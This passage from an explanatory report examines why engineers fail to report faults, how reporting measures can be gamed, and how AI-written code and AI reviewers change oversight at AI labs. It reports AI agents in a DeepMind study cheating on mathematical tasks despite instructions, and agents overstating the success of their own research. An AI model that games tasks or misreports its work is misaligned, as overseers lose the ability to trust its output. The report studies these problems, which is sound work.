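|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 21% | 60% | 94% |
| 8 | 9% | 55% | More than 99% |

In this model, extra witnesses make a report less likely. None of the engineers is frightened or indifferent to patients.

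The three studies of shared knowledge described earlier support the general idea, though not these exact numbers. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) reports all three studies in full. One was a correlational survey and another used an imaginary scenario, so it is uncertain how large the effect would be for a serious fault in a real system.

Hussain and colleagues argue that the effect is especially likely when a person's coworkers get on well with the manager, because the person can then reasonably think one of them has told him. An approachable manager could therefore hear less than he expects about faults that everybody knows about.

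Witnesses can also encourage each other. *Every voice has its bright and dark sides* reports that, in a study of daily experiences and an experiment, people who saw a coworker speak up tended to feel inspired and then speak up themselves. So eight witnesses may stay silent for weeks and then all object within a day of the first. An auditor can look for the bystander effect by comparing the share of faults the team raised when one person knew about them with the share it raised when several did. If the second share is smaller, people are probably waiting for each other.

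### Four measures and how to game them

**Planted faults** directly test whether staff notice problems and raise them. Software engineers have planted bugs since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones remain. The insurer could alter a test copy of its agent so that it refuses every claim for one kind of physiotherapy, then see who notices and whom they tell. Staff and leaders should agree beforehand that a test will happen at some point in the year. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the planted faults and confirm before launch that all of them are gone. If managers don't know which faults are planted, the test also shows whether they pass warnings on. It can't show whether leaders would delay a launch, because the exercise has to end before a delay has any consequences.

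A manager who wants a good result can choose obvious faults or hint at the date. The exercise can also do harm if an engineer mistakes a real fault for another test, so the team has to treat every fault as real until the person with the list says otherwise.

**An independent search for harm** shows what a reporting system misses. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined harm that reviewers had found among hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. It checked whether the hospitals' own systems had recorded each event. The systems had captured an estimated 14% of these events.

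Levy (2012) reports in *Tracking Adverse Events* that all 189 hospitals in the sample had a reporting system, and that administrators relied heavily on it to find problems. Staff reported 40 events, of which 28 led to investigations and 5 to policy changes. They failed to report the others partly because they misunderstood what counted as harm. If the 40 were 14% of all events, there were roughly 290 in total, and fewer than 2% of them changed a policy. That is close to the invented 3% for the insurer, although many of these events probably didn't call for a new policy. The figures are also old, and hospitals may report more now.

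In the hospitals, concerns were most often lost because staff didn't report them, whereas at the insurer they are most often lost because nobody considers them after they are raised. An organization therefore has to measure each step in its own process before deciding what to fix.

Organizations can game a search by defining serious harm narrowly or by choosing which records the searchers see. If the insurer counts a wrong refusal as serious only when the patient ends up in hospital, nearly all of its 15,600 wrong refusals a year will drop out of the count. Flooding the reporting system with trivial reports doesn't help the organization, because the searchers check whether the system contains the particular events they found.

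**Time to reply** takes the least effort to collect and is probably the easiest measure to game. Suppose managers answer 90 trivial concerns in a day each and 10 serious ones in 60 days each. The average is 6.9 days and the median is one day, and both look excellent. Managers can also shorten the recorded time by logging a concern only when they are ready to answer it. It is better to report the serious concerns separately, count from the date of the first email, and list the oldest one still open.

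**Anonymous surveys** can reach people who never raised an objection. But, as with anonymous reports, a team of eight is too small to hide who wrote what. A manager whose bonus depends on the results has a reason to pressure the team to answer favorably. Surveys also miss people who left in frustration, so a team can improve its score by driving out its critics.

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a method that makes it safer to answer survey questions honestly. In one common version, each person privately tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Have you kept quiet about a serious fault this year?" Those who get heads say yes regardless of the truth, and those who get tails answer truthfully, so a yes incriminates nobody. If 60% say yes, about 50 of those percentage points come from people who got heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so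 about 20% of staff have kept quiet. With 200 respondents, that estimate could easily be wrong by 14 points either way, so the method suits a whole company but not a single team.

### Who still reads the code

All of these measures assume that people can notice faults, and AI is quickly changing that at the companies that build it. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which cites the company's securities filing. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development on models, up from almost none in February. Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that "led" means Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic,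 or nearly six for every employee.

Google DeepMind describes a slower change. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that parts of AI research are becoming automated but humans remain involved. Google says about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (October 2026).

The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because a person can direct a change without writing any of it. The 88% figure also doesn't measure how closely anyone reviewed the code, since involvement could mean anything from giving an agent one instruction to reading every line it produces.

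The main reason to worry is the volume of code. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who once needed an hour to read a day's code would now need over 45 hours. Even if much of the extra code is routine, nobody can read it all with the same care.

Some AI-written code is already accepted without a recorded human check. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of AI agents' activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, found no human reviewer for 54.5% of 268 accepted changes by agents in larger or more popular public projects. The sample is small and the index is still in development. Public projects also often have a single maintainer, so they may not reflect what companies do.

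Human review can still make a large difference when people have time for it. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour unattended run in which the model worked to speed up one of Google's software tools. The project had nearly 17,000 automated tests, yet the engineers rejected four of the optimizations in review and released two. A person can review six changes carefully in a morning, but probably not several hundred.

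### AI reviewers

AI is also getting good at finding some kinds of faults. METR (2026) found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had clearly accelerated, but did not find a clear acceleration in the public record of improvements to algorithms. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the issues that human reviewers had missed, according to Tokenfeed's *Claude now writes 90% of Anthropic's code*.

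At the insurer, a reviewer that good would raise the number of faults noticed from 60 to about 73. If the later steps stayed the same, the number of changed decisions would rise only from 3 to 3.7. An AI reviewer could do much more if it reported everything it found, because it has no visa or unvested shares to lose and doesn't have to wait for a colleague to speak up first.

Suppose people notice only 30 of the 100 faults once AI writes most of the code, and an AI reviewer catches and reports a third of the other 70.

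| Situation | Faults raised | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People notice 60 faults, with no AI reviewer | 18 | 3 |
| People notice 30, with no AI reviewer | 9 | 1.5 |
| People notice 30, and leaders take AI warnings as seriously as human ones | 32 | 5.4 |
| People notice 30, and leaders take one AI warning in ten seriously | 32 | 2.7 |

If leaders listen to the AI reviewer, nearly twice as many decisions change as did originally. Otherwise, the insurer ends up slightly worse off than before, even though it has far more warnings on file.

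Leaders may have good reason to discount AI warnings if many are false alarms. Anthropic tried one way to filter out false alarms in an experiment where 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. The agents reviewed each other's findings on a shared forum, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. This method suits vulnerabilities because an agent can often confirm one by carrying out the attack. A wrongly refused insurance claim is harder to confirm, because somebody has to know what the policy covered and what the patient needed.

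Some AI agents have objected without anyone asking them to. In a Google DeepMind study, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures, and some found a way to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that about a quarter of the agents objected. One confirmed that the cheat worked, declined to use it, warned the others on a public board and filed a bug report. But skybrian points out in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* that nobody was monitoring the complaint box. The reports therefore had no effect on the people running the study.

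That is weak evidence about how an AI reviewer would behave inside a company. In the simulation, each problem was locked to whichever agent submitted first, so the cheats were taking problems from the honest agents. The honest agents therefore had something to gain by complaining, unlike a reviewer of insurance claims. About three-quarters of them did not push back, perhaps because many never noticed the cheating.

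An AI's claim that its own code works is also open to doubt. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could independently discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, and the article's subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise". A separate reviewer should help, but one that runs on the same model as the code's author may have the same blind spots.

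Leaders also control the AI reviewer. A manager who wants fewer warnings has to intimidate engineers one at a time, but can raise the AI reviewer's reporting threshold by changing one setting. An auditor should therefore ask who can change that setting and when they last did.

### What automation could do to the other steps

Engineers may find it harder to feel responsible for code that an AI wrote. An engineer who accepted an agent's code after a quick look can say that Claude wrote it, which is a new way to displace responsibility. On the other hand, if two engineers now supervise the work that eight used to do, each has fewer colleagues to wait for when someone needs to object. But if each engineer independently has a 20% chance of noticing a given fault, the chance that at least one notices falls from 83% with eight engineers to 36% with two. Engineers who notice a fault would have to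 become much more likely to speak up to make up for that loss.

The final step may get easier, because AI makes many repairs faster. Indifferent leaders who refuse a fix that would take a month may accept one that an agent can write overnight. This won't help when the repair is slow for other reasons, such as a clinical check of 400 claims, or when leaders profit from the fault.

Experts disagree about how far this will go. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, notes that some observers expect automated research to make it harder for people to understand and control AI, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Anthropic itself warned in September 2026 that models that speed up their own development could become harder to understand or control.

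None of this evidence measures staff objections directly. The companies' figures show who wrote the code or led the research, and the GitHub sample shows whether a person formally reviewed a change. Neither shows whether staff now notice fewer serious faults, feel less responsible for them or raise them less often, or whether leaders act on an AI reviewer's warning as readily as on an engineer's.

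A company could answer part of this itself by planting the same kinds of fault in code written by people and code written by AI, then comparing how many staff notice and raise in each. The test would need to be fairly large. With 20 faults in each group, a gap as large as 12 raised against 6 would come up by luck about one time in ten, even if staff treated both kinds of code alike. With 50 in each group, a gap of 30 against 15 would be unlikely to be luck.
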